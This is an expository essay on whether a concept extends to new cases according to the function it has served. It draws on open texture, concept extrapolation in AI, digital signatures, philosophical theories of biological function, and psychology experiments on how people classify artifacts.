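# Extending a concept by the function it served

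## What it means to extend a concept by its function

People use concepts to sort things. Someone who has the concept *cat* can pick out cats, count them, and draw conclusions about an animal from the fact that it is a cat. A concept's extension is the set of things to which it correctly applies. People learn a concept from a small part of its extension, the familiar examples called paradigm cases. A child meets a few dozen cats, or a law student reads a few dozen contracts, and can then apply the concept to cats or contracts they have never seen. They usually do this without noticing. Sometimes, however, people meet a novel case, one outside the range in which they have so far applied the concept, and they do not know whether the concept applies, or they disagree about it.

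One proposal for such cases, here called the functional criterion, is that a concept applies to a new thing if and only if applying it would serve the purpose the concept has served before.

### Why past uses leave the next case open

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that the past use of a word does not fully fix what it applies to, a feature he called "open texture". If he was right, a criterion is needed for the cases that past use leaves open. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of *a*. Waismann imagined a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back from the dead. Past use of "cat" does not settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties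 or a new species. English speakers have always taken it for granted that cats do no such thing, so they never had to choose among features that they had always found together.

This differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use. No such stipulation settles the giant cat and every case like it, because whoever writes the definition does not know in advance what the next doubtful case will be.

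Many philosophers would make an exception for words such as "gold". On a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and chemists can discover whether a strange new metal has that nature. Waismann thought that even "gold" was open, since a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new sort of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts leave the metaphysics undecided but point out that people have other purposes besides scientific ones. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. If the relevant likeness depends on what the classification is for, we have already accepted much of the functional criterion.

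*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different complaint, that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points from epistemic ones. A speaker may be uncertain whether the animal is a cat even when there is a fact of the matter, and there is something to decide only when there is no such fact. The complaint seems fair against the passage about the cat, where Waismann wonders whether he must pat the creature and make it purr before he can be sure. It is weaker against Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which concerns what use and the facts determine, not what anyone can verify.

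Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, calls Waismann's examples extravagant, and they are. A duller one comes from computer science. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, described it to Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Every training image shows two digits, one above the other: either two zeros, with the label "zero", or two ones, with the label "one". What should the program answer when it meets a zero above a one? The labels fit the rule "go by the top digit" and the rule "go by the bottom digit" equally well. They also fit hundreds of rules that no human would think of, such as going by the upper left curve of one of the zeros. More images of the old sort would not help. Images in which the features come apart do help, but they only reveal which rules now disagree, and somebody still has to choose. (Kripke's puzzle about "quus", a deviant rule that agrees with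 addition on every sum anyone has yet done, carries the difficulty into arithmetic.)

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the model of the world changes and the features or concepts used to define a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to the new model. He puts all such cases on one continuum, from a car in a new color, which is trivially still a car, to upheavals in physics. He remarked that some old concepts have only one real successor, while others, such as "temperature", have several. He cares about this because people state the goals of AI systems in everyday concepts, and a system may then learn or do things they didn't foresee when they stated the goal.

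*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, says that concepts splinter because nearly all human concepts stand for bundles of correlated features. It says an extension should preserve as much of the concept's meaning as possible, but this leaves open which features to preserve when they no longer occur together. Under the functional criterion, an extension should preserve whatever the concept needs to keep doing its job. Armstrong suggested something close to this in a reply to Filan, who had asked why a wish for a high bank balance should not turn into a wish for a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length, since all past behavior fits either wish. Armstrong answered that nobody should expect such a reversal without some evidence for it, and that he would also want to find out what the person wanted the balance for.

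### The schema

Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. People kept concept C in use because applying it did job J.
2. Therefore C applies to a novel case *x* if and only if applying C to *x* does J.

As it stands, this argument is not valid. Its premise is a historical or psychological explanation of why people still have the concept, but its conclusion is about how to apply the concept correctly. A defender has to argue for the missing premise, which is roughly that a concept correctly applies to whatever it must apply to in order to continue doing the job that kept it in use. "Job" is also ambiguous, since it may mean either the past effect that explains why people still have the concept or what the concept contributes now.

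A defender of the conclusion may mean that *x* fell under C all along, so that anyone who works out the job discovers something about C's extension. The job is then a fact about established use that Waismann overlooked, and there is less open texture than he supposed. Or the defender may grant Waismann that the matter was open and offer J as a good reason for settling it one way. This claim is easier to defend but weaker, because people who settled the matter on other grounds would have made no mistake. Shapiro and Roberts mention that, instead of settling the matter with the old word, a community may let the word take on several senses or coin new terms.

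### The signature as an example

Suppose the grain merchants of a port have always closed their bargains with a name in ink at the foot of a letter. They have kept the concept *signature* because sorting signed letters from unsigned ones lets them know which letters they can hold a sender to. Then they receive two new kinds of document. One is an order sent by wire, followed by a long string of digits that the sender computed from the text of the order and a secret key. The other is a brochure, printed in ten thousand copies, with a reproduction of the director's handwritten name at the foot. Only the reproduced name looks like the paradigm cases of a signature. By the functional criterion, however, the digits are a signature and the reproduced name is not, because a merchant who files the order with his signed letters can enforce it, while the brochure is only an advertisement.

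Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, specified a digital replacement for written signatures solely by what signatures do in business. Each user must be able to produce a message that anyone can check and that nobody else, including the recipient, could have produced. They were concerned about a stockbroker forging a client's orders, or a client disowning an order that had lost money. Their solution uses a pair of keys, one public and one secret, and nobody can feasibly compute the secret key from the public one. The signer transforms the message with the secret key. Anyone can undo the transformation with the public key, and if sensible text comes out, the holder of the secret key must have sent it. Unlike a handwritten signature, the result changes with every message, so a bank clerk could not learn to recognize it by its shape.

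Here the criterion gives the answer most people would want, but it can still go wrong in three places. The same example illustrates all three.

J may not be definite. The United Nations guide to the Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), a template for national statutes, follows the schema closely. It considers what purposes the old paper requirements served and how electronic messages might serve them. According to the guide, a signature identifies a person, makes it certain that this person took part in the act of signing, and ties the person to the content. Depending on the document, it may also show an intent to be bound, or that someone was at a given place at a given time. The guide treats two of these functions as basic, identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content.

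They had good reason to be selective. For the neighboring notion of "writing" they listed eleven functions, including that the document should remain unaltered, but they did not require all of them, since a note in pencil may count as writing even though it can be erased. If J includes everything a concept has been good for, even some paradigm cases fail the test. Otherwise, someone has to choose which functions to include, and different choices yield different extensions.

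According to the Law Commission's *Electronic execution of documents* (2019), courts in England and Wales ask whether the way a person signed shows an intention to authenticate the document, in the light of all the circumstances. They have accepted an X, the words "Your loving mother", a name typed at the bottom of an email and a click on a box marked "I accept". None of these meets Diffie and Hellman's specification, since anybody can type a name. A server that attaches a cryptographic signature to every outgoing message, with no human reading any of them, does meet it but might well fail the legal test. The courts have also accepted a stamp of a handwritten signature, so a director who stamps a contract has signed it. The facsimile on the brochure fails only because nobody meant to authenticate anything by it.

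Even if everyone agrees that J consists of the drafters' two basic functions, things quite unlike any paradigm case may serve it. A film of the sender nodding over the contract identifies her and confirms her approval, and so does a bystander who remembers the event. Few people would call the bystander a signature. A defender can add to J, for instance by requiring that the mark travel with the document, but each addition needs an independent reason. If the only reason is that it makes the verdicts match the familiar examples, then the verdicts are based on those examples rather than on the function.

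The United Nations drafters avoided this problem. They considered stretching the notion of a signature to cover computer-based techniques, but instead left the old legal concepts unchanged and gave the same legal recognition to electronic messages that perform the basic functions. One can treat *x* as if it were a C, for a stated purpose, without holding that *x* is a C. The functional criterion makes the stronger claim that *x* is a C, and the success of the weaker policy is not evidence for it. Some legislatures do not go even as far as the weaker policy. A later United Nations document on authentication contrasts the "minimalist" approach, which admits any sufficiently reliable technology meant to serve certain functions, with an approach tied to specific technologies.

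Last, J may not be worth serving. Suppose the merchants had really insisted on ink because it kept people who could not write out of the grain trade. Then calling an X a signature would not serve J, so by the criterion an X would not be one. Someone who objects to that verdict may understand the function perfectly well and think it a bad one. A milder problem arises when a function has lapsed. English law requires extra formalities for documents called deeds, including a witness who is physically present at the signing, and the Law Commission recommended that a future review consider whether the concept of a deed is still fit for purpose. Until someone answers that question, it is not much use to ask which new documents would serve the purpose.

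### Things, representations and practices

So far, "function" has referred both to what a thing does and to what the concept of that thing does. A signature identifies an author, while merchants use the concept *signature* to sort their mail. These two functions are so closely related that the difference is easy to miss, and it is easier to see with knives.

A function can belong to the thing classified, to the brain state that represents it, or to the practice of classifying it. A knife's function is to cut, and the evidence for this lies in what its maker intended, what its owners do with it, and how people name odd objects in psychology experiments. When someone sees a knife, a state in their brain represents it and guides their hand away from the blade. The evidence for what that state is for lies in how the mechanism works and in the evolution or learning that produced it, and the knife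 maker's intentions are not relevant. The practice of classifying things as knives lets people ask for a knife, keep knives away from children and ban them from aircraft. Arguments about the function of a practice draw on its history or on what a community would lack without it.

Whether a concept extends to a new case can depend on whether we consider the function of the thing classified, of the mental representation, or of the practice of classifying. A shard of glass cuts as well as many knives. Whether a security officer should confiscate it under a rule against knives depends on the rule's purpose, and whether a passenger's visual system represents it as a knife is a separate question for neuroscience. Some things that people classify, such as gold in the ground or a death, have no function of their own, yet people have strong reasons to tell gold from pyrite and the dead from the living.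 For such concepts, the functional criterion can only concern the representation or the practice.

In the schema, J is the job done by the practice of *applying* C. The schema therefore differs from the principle that *x* is a C because *x* does what Cs do, which is plausible for knives but useless for gold. Evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other. But suppose a merchant tells a nervous customer that a forged mark is a signature, and the customer calms down and pays. Applying the word has done some good, but the mark is still a forgery. J must therefore be the job that the general practice of applying C has done, not a benefit someone gets from applying it once.

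## Selected effects and causal roles as two notions of function

Philosophers of biology have defined both senses of "job", the past effect and the present contribution, with some care, mostly using hearts and wings as examples. Most people have firm opinions about what these are for, so we can easily check the definitions against those opinions before turning to concepts.

### The effect that explains why a thing exists

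A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. To account for the difference, Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the thumping doesn't explain why they have them.

Although it sounds circular, an effect of hearts can explain why there are hearts, because what earlier hearts did helps explain why later ones exist. The philosopher Garson illustrates this with zebras, whose stripes deter biting flies. Flies bothered striped zebras less than stripeless ones, so the striped zebras left more offspring, and this is part of the reason there are striped zebras today.

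Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that Wright refused to reduce "because X does Z" to a claim about what things like X did in the past, and that he never said how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present. Her own definition, first published in 1984, is historical. Very roughly, an item A can have the function F in either of two ways. In the first, A is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of features A has inherited from them, and A exists because they did F. In the second, A is the product of a device whose own function is F and which normally gets F done by producing things like A. A's function is then derived. For example, a can opener built on an entirely new principle copies no earlier can opener, but it derives the function of opening cans from its inventor's purpose, and it has that function even if it never opens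 a can.

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a narrower view, on which the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Her definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), has four parts:

1. The function belongs to a particular item X of an organism O, such as one person's heart.
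2. It is something that items of X's type did. X itself need not do it.
3. By doing it, they added to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors, that is, to their success in passing on their genes, whether through their own offspring or through relatives.
4. This effect caused natural selection to favor the genotype that X expresses.

The fourth part excludes lucky benefits. Frankfurt and Poole pointed out in 1966 that heart sounds help people survive because doctors use them in diagnosis. But natural selection did not favor the genes for hearts for that reason, so making sounds is not a function of the heart.

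### The contribution to what a system can do

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, had already argued that explanations of this sort misunderstand evolution. Some single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, which expels the excess water that seeps in. Marine species have the vacuole too, although they have no excess water to expel. Cummins reasoned that the vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in both, so the reason cannot be that it expels water. Mutation produces genetic plans regardless of their effects, and natural selection only weeds out the bad ones afterwards.

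Garson claims less for function statements than Cummins supposed. He thinks they partly explain why a trait now occurs at some frequency, possibly a very low one, in a population. This is compatible with mutation having first produced the vacuole. The reply seems sufficient, and it can also be made for concepts. If merchants kept the concept *signature* because it was useful, it does not matter how anyone first thought of it.

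Cummins preferred to use functions to explain what a system is able to do. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker can do some simpler task, and because the tasks follow one another in the right order. Of the many things a worker can do, his function on the line is the one that figures in this explanation. In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of how s is able to ψ, if and only if:

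1. x is capable of φ-ing in s;
2. A is an appropriate and adequate explanation of s's capacity to ψ;
3. x's capacity to φ in s is part of that explanation.

For the heart, s is the circulatory system, ψ-ing is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and φ-ing is pumping. The definition does not mention history, and it assigns functions only relative to an analysis. Relative to an analysis of some psychological capacity, the heart might well function as a noise-maker. Millikan adds that clouds function as rain producers relative to the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose.

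One may worry that Cummins's account makes every effect a function relative to something. He considered a mock analysis in which the heart's beating explains the throbbing noise of the whole circulatory system. He thought talk of functions has little point there, because the part's capacity hardly differs from the whole's. It has more point when simple capacities, suitably organized, explain a sophisticated capacity of a different type. He conceded that this is a matter of degree, so the line between functions and side effects is less sharp on his account than on Neander's.

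### Lost functions and damaged organs

A penguin's flippers descend from the wings of birds that flew, but they are not for flying. They would be if every past effect that helped to spread the trait counted as its function. Griffiths (1993) and Godfrey-Smith (1994) therefore proposed a modern-history version of the account, in which only recent selection determines a trait's function. Recent selection has favored flippers that are good for diving. This selection can continue even when every penguin has flippers, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. Selection stops if there is no variation at all for a time, and Schwartz (1999) suggested that the trait keeps its function during such periods as long as it is still useful.

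Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, objects that no defender of the historical approach has explained how a trait can lose a function. Ostrich wings exist partly because their remote precursors were good for flight, and that remains true however many generations pass. The objection has some force. The modern-history version specifies which part of the past counts, but if functions are whatever explains a thing's existence, it is not obvious why older causes should be excluded or where the cutoff should be. Griffiths himself has since become a critic. Kingsbury (2022), in *The selected effects account of biological function reconsidered*, lists him among those who argue that the account does not fit biologists' detailed knowledge of selection.

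Cummins's account applies to penguins without modification. Their flippers do not enable them to fly, so enabling flight is not a function of the flippers. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, or even began to harm them, Cummins would still say that their wings have the function of enabling flight, because flight is a complex capacity that the wings explain. A modern-history theorist would say that the wings lose this function after a long enough period without selection for flight.

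Historical accounts handle a diseased heart that cannot pump better than causal-role accounts do. Neander's definition concerns what hearts did in the patient's ancestors, so pumping is still this heart's function, and the heart is failing to perform it. Under the first part of Cummins's definition, the heart does not have this function because it is not capable of pumping, so it cannot be malfunctioning. Some of those who favor causal roles reply that biology does not need this notion of malfunction. Others take abnormal functioning to be whatever is statistically atypical. Millikan answers that failure may be typical, since perhaps most mating displays attract no mate. This does not quite refute the statistical view, because an unsuccessful display need not be defective. Her other argument, which is harder to answer, is that something has to put the heart that cannot pump into the same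 category as hearts that can. Resemblance is not enough, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one.

Garson, following Neander, thinks that biologists use "function" in more than one sense and that only one of these senses allows for malfunction. Biology may need nothing more than this distinction, but anyone applying the functional criterion also has to specify which sense of "job" is meant, because the result may depend on it.

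### What keeps a concept in existence

No gene codes for the concept *signature*, so Neander's definition does not apply to it directly. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff traces to the early 1990s the related objection that selected effects cannot account for contents as new as "democracy". Millikan intended her definition to cover such cases, and she applies it to words, customs and learned behavior. Papineau (1984) and Dretske (1986) also allow that learning can give something a function.

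Garson goes further and drops the requirement of copying. On his account, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction *or its differential retention* in a population. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant may keep using a piercing cry because that cry brings the father sooner than a softer one does. The account may now include too much. On a beach the soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that the hardness of a rock has the function of resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring a population, and whether this works depends on why the rocks on a beach are not one.

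Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, in *Conceptual Innovation, Function First* (2020), apply a historical account to concepts and replace fitness with benefit. Roughly, a concept has the function of producing an effect E in some system if it produced E in the past, E benefited the system, and that benefit helps to explain why the concept still exists there. The merchants' concept *signature* let them know which letters they could enforce. This protected their trade, which is why they kept using the concept and teaching it to their clerks. The benefit condition also excludes the rocks, since rocks have no interests for hardness to serve. The benefit need not be respectable, so shutting out competitors who could not write would qualify.

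It is less clear what counts as selection for concepts than for hearts. Copying seems the nearest thing to heredity. A child picks up *cat* from adults, who still have the concept partly because it has served them well. But people also copy concepts because someone teaches them, and teachers may have reasons of their own. Suppose that medical students once learned to classify illnesses by the four bodily humors because patients trusted physicians who talked that way. Those concepts would then have stayed in circulation because they won trust, not because they helped physicians discover what was wrong with anybody. By the functional criterion, a newly discovered fever would be an excess of yellow bile if calling it one reassured the patient. Hardly anyone would accept this, so a defender of the criterion has to explain why winning trust is the wrong sort of effect.

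A concept might also be selected merely by staying in use, without being copied. A clerk who tries two ways of sorting the mail and drops the slower one has selected a concept, in Garson's sense, from among his own habits. He may keep it because it saves him trouble with his employer, while the port as a whole keeps it because it makes bargains enforceable, so the same concept may have different functions for the clerk and for the port. Some concepts, such as *not*, may never have had a rival in any community, and without rivals there is no selection. One then has to say, as Schwartz does about traits that no longer vary, that the concept has its function because it is still useful, which adds part of the causal-role account to the historical one.

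To identify a concept's causal-role function, one picks a capacity of the people who use it and asks what the concept contributes to that capacity. Choosing the capacity is difficult because different choices could favor different extensions. *Signature*, for example, contributes both to the merchants' capacity to enforce bargains and to a bank's capacity to detect fraud. In *How Should We Think about Linguistic Function?*, Amie Thomasson looks for a suitable notion of function in a tradition of linguists who ask what a form of speech enables speakers to do. For example, a language in which speakers can turn "it froze" into "the freezing" gives them something to measure and compare. This notion is close to a causal role, because one can see what the form contributes without knowing why it spread. The form may also have spread because of that contribution, in which case the two notions of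 function agree.

### A coin detector moves to Panama

Daniel Dennett devised an example in which the two notions can imply different functions for a single mechanism. A drinks machine in the United States contains a detector for US quarters. When a quarter drops in, the detector enters a state Dennett calls Q, and the customer gets a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the detector into state Q, and everyone would call that a mistake. Then the machine goes to Panama without any internal changes. There, a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same effect on it as a quarter.

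On the selected-effect notion, the detector has the derived function of detecting US quarters, because its designers built it for that. If the machine arrives in Panama by accident, its response to the first local coin is a mistake, like its response to the slug, even if the new owner is pleased with it. The function changes when success with local coins begins to explain why the machine is there. If a Panamanian bottler ordered this model because it takes quarter-balboas, his purpose gives it the new function, perhaps before it has received any local coins. If he tried out several machines and kept this one because it worked, it acquires the function when he keeps it, at least on Garson's view. If he never compared it with anything, it is hard to say when the function changes.

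On the causal-role notion, the answer depends on the capacity being explained. Relative to the machine's capacity to exchange drinks for metal discs of a certain size and weight, state Q plays the same role in both countries, and its function never changes. Relative to the bottler's capacity to earn money in the local coin, Q has a new function as soon as somebody plugs the machine in, with no history required. However, when the detector accepts a slug, the owner loses a drink, but Cummins's definition provides no sense in which the detector has gone wrong, because it has done exactly what it is capable of doing.

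The quarter-balboa is a novel case for the detector. The selected-effect notion need not count against novel cases, even though no past response to them can explain why anything exists now. The designers' machine detected US quarters, and it also took in money that its owner could spend. If its function was to detect US quarters, accepting the local coin in Panama is an error. If its function was to take in spendable money, accepting the coin performs the old function in a new place. A defender of the functional criterion therefore has to choose between descriptions of the past effect, and the fact that selection occurred is not enough to decide between them. Dennett concluded that there is no deeper fact about what Q really means, and he thought the same was true of people's mental states.

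### Functions without a history

Historical accounts have a consequence that many philosophers find absurd. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces a creature, known as Swampman, that is identical to him molecule for molecule. Swampman has no ancestors and nobody designed it, so if functions depend on history, its heart does not have the function of pumping. On teleosemantic theories, which derive the content of mental states from functions, it has no thoughts about anything either.

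Millikan accepts the consequence for hearts and eyes. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, as a chemist says what gold is. Fool's gold is not a counterexample to chemistry just because it fools people. She says that in the actual world nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever come about without the right sort of history, so present structure is an excellent sign of function, but function does not consist in that structure. She also points out that no part of the double could be defective. If its heart beat irregularly, it would be a bad heart compared with Davidson's, but nothing in the double's past makes Davidson's heart the standard.

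How well this reply works depends on what the definition is for. It won't satisfy anyone who wants to know what people mean by "function", since most people would readily say that the double's heart is for pumping. Neander thought Millikan was wrong to defend the theory by rejecting conceptual analysis, and defended it instead by analyzing the concept that biologists use. Garson sides with Millikan.

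Some accounts of function do not appeal to history. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) identify a trait's function with its current contribution to fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function at once. But a heart that cannot pump contributes nothing now, so the diseased heart is a problem again. Nanay (2010) proposed that a thing has the function of doing E if doing E would contribute to the organism's fitness or to its users' goals. A diseased heart passes this test, because pumping would help the patient. But a diabetic's appendix would also pass, because secreting insulin would help him, and nobody thinks his appendix is malfunctioning because it does not secrete insulin. An account of this kind has to limit the suppositions it allows, and the natural limit, what appendixes normally do, needs a standard of normality. Using what most appendixes do now as the standard raises Millikan's question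 about typical failure again, while using what they did in the past makes the account depend on history.

Concepts without a history are fairly common, although a complete human being who appears in a swamp is only a thought experiment. When Diffie and Hellman described a digital signature in 1976, nobody had yet kept the concept in use because of anything it did. A historical account can still derive a function for it from their purpose, which was to settle disputes over electronic messages. If companies later kept using the concept mainly because their insurers required it, satisfying insurers would begin to explain why people still had the concept. On a modern-history view, that might in time replace the function its inventors had in mind.

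## How people classify artifacts by intended function, present use and appearance

A new kind of can opener can get its function from its inventor's purpose before it has opened any cans. Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people classify artifacts, the things people make for some purpose, by the maker's purpose, by what the owner does with them, or by how they look. The maker's purpose resembles a selected-effect function because it lies in the past and helps explain why the thing exists, while present use resembles a causal role. With most artifacts, the purpose, use and appearance all fit the same category, so experimenters have to invent objects for which they fit different ones.

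At a workshop in 1986 and in a chapter published in 1989, Lance Rips described an object that looked like an umbrella but that its maker had produced for use as a lampshade. *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (Malt and Johnson, 1989) reports that people tended to classify it as a lampshade. The result encouraged psychologists who thought that a concept has two parts, typical features for quick identification and a "core" that decides membership when those features are not enough. The core of *tiger* might be a genetic code and the core of *gold* an atomic weight. Function was the obvious candidate for *lampshade* and *chair*. But a core has to decide every case, and Rips had shown only that intended function may outweigh appearance.

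### Rubber sweaters and boats without passengers

Malt and Johnson doubted that an artifact's function determines its category. If a bench is for seating several people cheaply outdoors, then a six-foot-high platform with seats, an awning and a rope ladder would serve that function, but they expected that many people would not call it a bench. They tested the idea on twelve everyday categories. Separate groups of 20 to 24 people had first described what each kind of thing is for, in enough detail to distinguish it from similar things, and confirmed that the descriptions of function and appearance brought the right category to mind.

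In Malt and Johnson's first experiment, 40 people read descriptions of objects and rated whether each belonged to a category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 for "can't decide". Every object had the category's standard function, but half of the descriptions gave the usual features and half gave odd ones. The odd sweater was a rubber garment with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves, which people wore over a shirt to keep the arms and upper body warm. Objects with the usual features had a mean rating of 6.58, and objects with odd features 4.35. Seven of the twelve odd objects had means above the midpoint, and five had means below it. Malt and Johnson concluded that having the right function is not enough to make an object a member of a category.

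The second experiment kept the usual appearance and changed the function. Fifty-six people received descriptions in four versions. Every version of the boat was wedge-shaped and had a sail, an anchor and wooden sides.

| Version | Purpose of the boat-like object | Mean rating, all twelve categories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | To carry people over water for work or recreation | 6.54 |
| Related | To hold dangerous criminals or exiles offshore | 5.17 |
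| Bizarre | To shelter and transport marine animals on their way back to the wild | 4.67 |
| Denial | To collect marine samples under sterile conditions, with nobody ever allowed aboard | 4.14 |

Mean ratings were above the midpoint for eleven of the twelve objects with a related function, nine of those with a bizarre function, and even seven of the twelve whose descriptions ruled out the normal function. Malt and Johnson concluded that the function is not necessary either. They published a journal version of the work in 1992.

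The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A mean of 4.14 is almost exactly "can't decide", but it could come from people who were all undecided or from a group split evenly between those sure that the object was a boat and those sure it was not. Malt and Johnson report how many objects fell on each side of the midpoint but not how far from it. The sample items also mix two notions of function, since the rubber garment "is used" to provide warmth while the boat "is made" to carry people. Someone who thinks only the maker's purpose matters could therefore accept the result about the sweater without changing their view. The ratings do show that appearance makes a large difference when the function stays the same, which is hard to explain if function is the core.

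Malt and Johnson considered the objection that they had defined the functions too narrowly, and answered that broader functions would no longer distinguish one category from another. If a boat is anything for holding objects above water, then a life preserver is a boat, and if a couch is anything for sitting on, then a stool is a couch. Broader categories are even harder to define by function. A vehicle might be for getting people from one place to another without much effort, but so is an escalator. Adding that a vehicle must have wheels or an engine excludes sleighs, and it also treats appearance as part of function. The United Nations guide had the same problem with signatures.

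### What the maker set out to make

Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that what an artifact is depends on what kind of thing its maker intended to make. On his account, roughly, something is a boat if someone intended to make the same kind of thing as existing boats and succeeded. Its appearance and possible uses matter only as evidence of that intention. This explains both of Malt and Johnson's results. Nobody who wanted to make a sweater would choose rubber and buckles, so readers infer that the maker intended to make something else. Someone who gives a vessel a sail, an anchor and wooden sides presumably intended to build a boat, even if it never carries anyone.

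The explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and Malt and Johnson had not asked anyone what they thought the maker intended. Susan Gelman and Bloom tested the idea more directly in 2000. They told three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults how objects had come about, and asked what the objects were. For example, a newspaper might have become hat-shaped because someone folded it carefully or because of an accident. Even three-year-olds were more likely to use the artifact's name, such as "hat", when the shape was deliberate. This is good evidence that intention matters, because the object looks the same and could be worn equally well in both stories. But it does not show which intention matters, since someone who folds a newspaper into a hat normally intends both to make a hat and to make something to wear.

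A maker can intend an artifact to serve a function without intending it to belong to a particular kind. An engineer who builds the first hovercraft intends it to carry people over water, but may have no view on whether she is building a new kind of boat or a rival to boats. If carrying people over water is what boats are for, the hovercraft is a boat on an account based on intended function. On Bloom's account, whether it is a boat depends on an intention she may never have formed. Diffie and Hellman likewise knew exactly what their digital replacement for signatures had to do, but a replacement for signatures may or may not be a signature. Bloom's account is therefore most useful for familiar kinds of artifact, which their makers already know, and less useful for novel ones, where people most want guidance.

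Kelemen and Carey (2007) argue that people classify artifacts by intended function. In their view, people think about artifacts and natural kinds, such as gold or tigers, in much the same way, using causal explanations. A maker's purpose explains why a teapot has a spout, just as a tiger's hidden nature explains its stripes. Dennett had called explaining a thing by its intended purpose the "design stance". Psychologists often contrast artifacts with natural kinds, because no science studies the underlying nature of chairs and it matters little what a chair is made from.

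If people take the design stance, they should keep a broken object in its category. In *How Children and Adults Name Broken Objects*, Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris (2002) compared broken objects with objects whose design kept them from working. Adults and ten-year-olds preferred, without prompting, to extend the category's name to the broken ones, even when the category was new to them. Younger children did not. Someone who went only by what a thing can do now would have no reason to treat the two kinds differently, since neither worked at the time of the test. The adults' treatment of broken objects parallels how a diseased heart is classified under historical accounts of function.

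### A teapot in the garden

In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) asked people to classify objects made for one purpose but now used for another. For example, participants decided whether an object made for making tea but now used by someone else to water flowers was a teapot or a watering can. Adults went by the original function, as D. G. Hall had found in an unpublished 1995 study. Six-year-olds did too, while younger children showed no clear preference.

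Psychologists disagree about the age at which design begins to matter. Defeyter, Avons and German (2007) describe one group who put it at about four or earlier and another at around six. Part of the disagreement is about what the experiments with younger children measure. Three- and four-year-olds will sometimes extend a name to a new object because of its function, but Truxaw et al. (2006) point out that these children may be responding to any sensible purpose the object could serve, and not to what its creator intended. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) report a similar proposal, that younger children accept whatever goal they have seen somebody pursue with an object, so long as the object's mechanics do not favor one goal over another. Matan and Carey's question separates the two explanations because both purposes are sensible but only one was the maker's. The newspaper hat separates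 them less cleanly, because a child who is told that somebody folded the paper on purpose also learns that somebody had a goal for it.

If younger children do classify artifacts by any goal they see someone use them for, then people first learn artifact concepts from present use and later give priority to the function the maker intended. Coming first would not make present use the better criterion, just as a child's first idea that a whale is a fish does not show what whales are.

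Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004) tested a theory on which the maker's purpose counts for less than Matan and Carey's results suggest. They distinguish four things that people may know about an object: its design history, its physical structure, the goal of the person now using it, and what that person does with it. The structure and the action are the immediate causes of what happens, while the history and the goal are more distant causes. The theory makes two predictions about what people take an object's function to be:

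1. If people know the immediate causes fully, the distant ones make no difference.
2. If the immediate causes are unclear, people use the distant ones to work out what the immediate ones probably are, and so the distant ones influence the judgment indirectly.

Seven experiments supported these predictions. The reasoning is like that of a cook who sees that a bowl has no holes. She knows it will not strain pasta, even if she is told that somebody made it as a colander. Before looking, she would reasonably have taken that information as a sign that the bowl had holes. Earlier experiments by Chaigneau had suggested a larger role for history, since a fault in any one of the four components lowered people's judgments of how well the object functioned.

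These findings probably conflict less than they seem to with the verdict on the teapot. A vessel with a spout can hold tea or water for the flowers, so its structure favors neither category. Using it to water flowers favors the category that adults reject, so their judgment must rest on design history. Besides, Matan and Carey asked what the object *is*, while the two predictions concern its function. Someone can agree that the vessel functions well as a watering can today and still call it a teapot.

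Objects that nearly everybody now uses for something new are a harder test than an object that one person uses differently for an afternoon in the garden. Many families that own no pipe, for example, buy pipe cleaners for children's crafts. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe (2021) studied objects that were designed for one purpose and are now widely used for another. They separated two judgments that the phrase "what it's for" can express. To think that pipe cleaners are for crafts is to ascribe a purpose to them. To think that they exist, or have wire in the middle, because of crafts is to explain them by that purpose. The two judgments diverged across four experiments. Three of the factors that Joo and colleagues examined affected whether people ascribed a purpose, while another did not.

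People's answers may not reveal a single "function", because someone can consistently ascribe a purpose to an object based on its present use and explain the object by its design. An experimenter who asks only what an object is for will learn which purpose people ascribe to it, but not which purpose they think accounts for it. The selected-effect and causal-role notions of function thus seem to have counterparts in ordinary thought about household goods.

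### Are bees for making honey?

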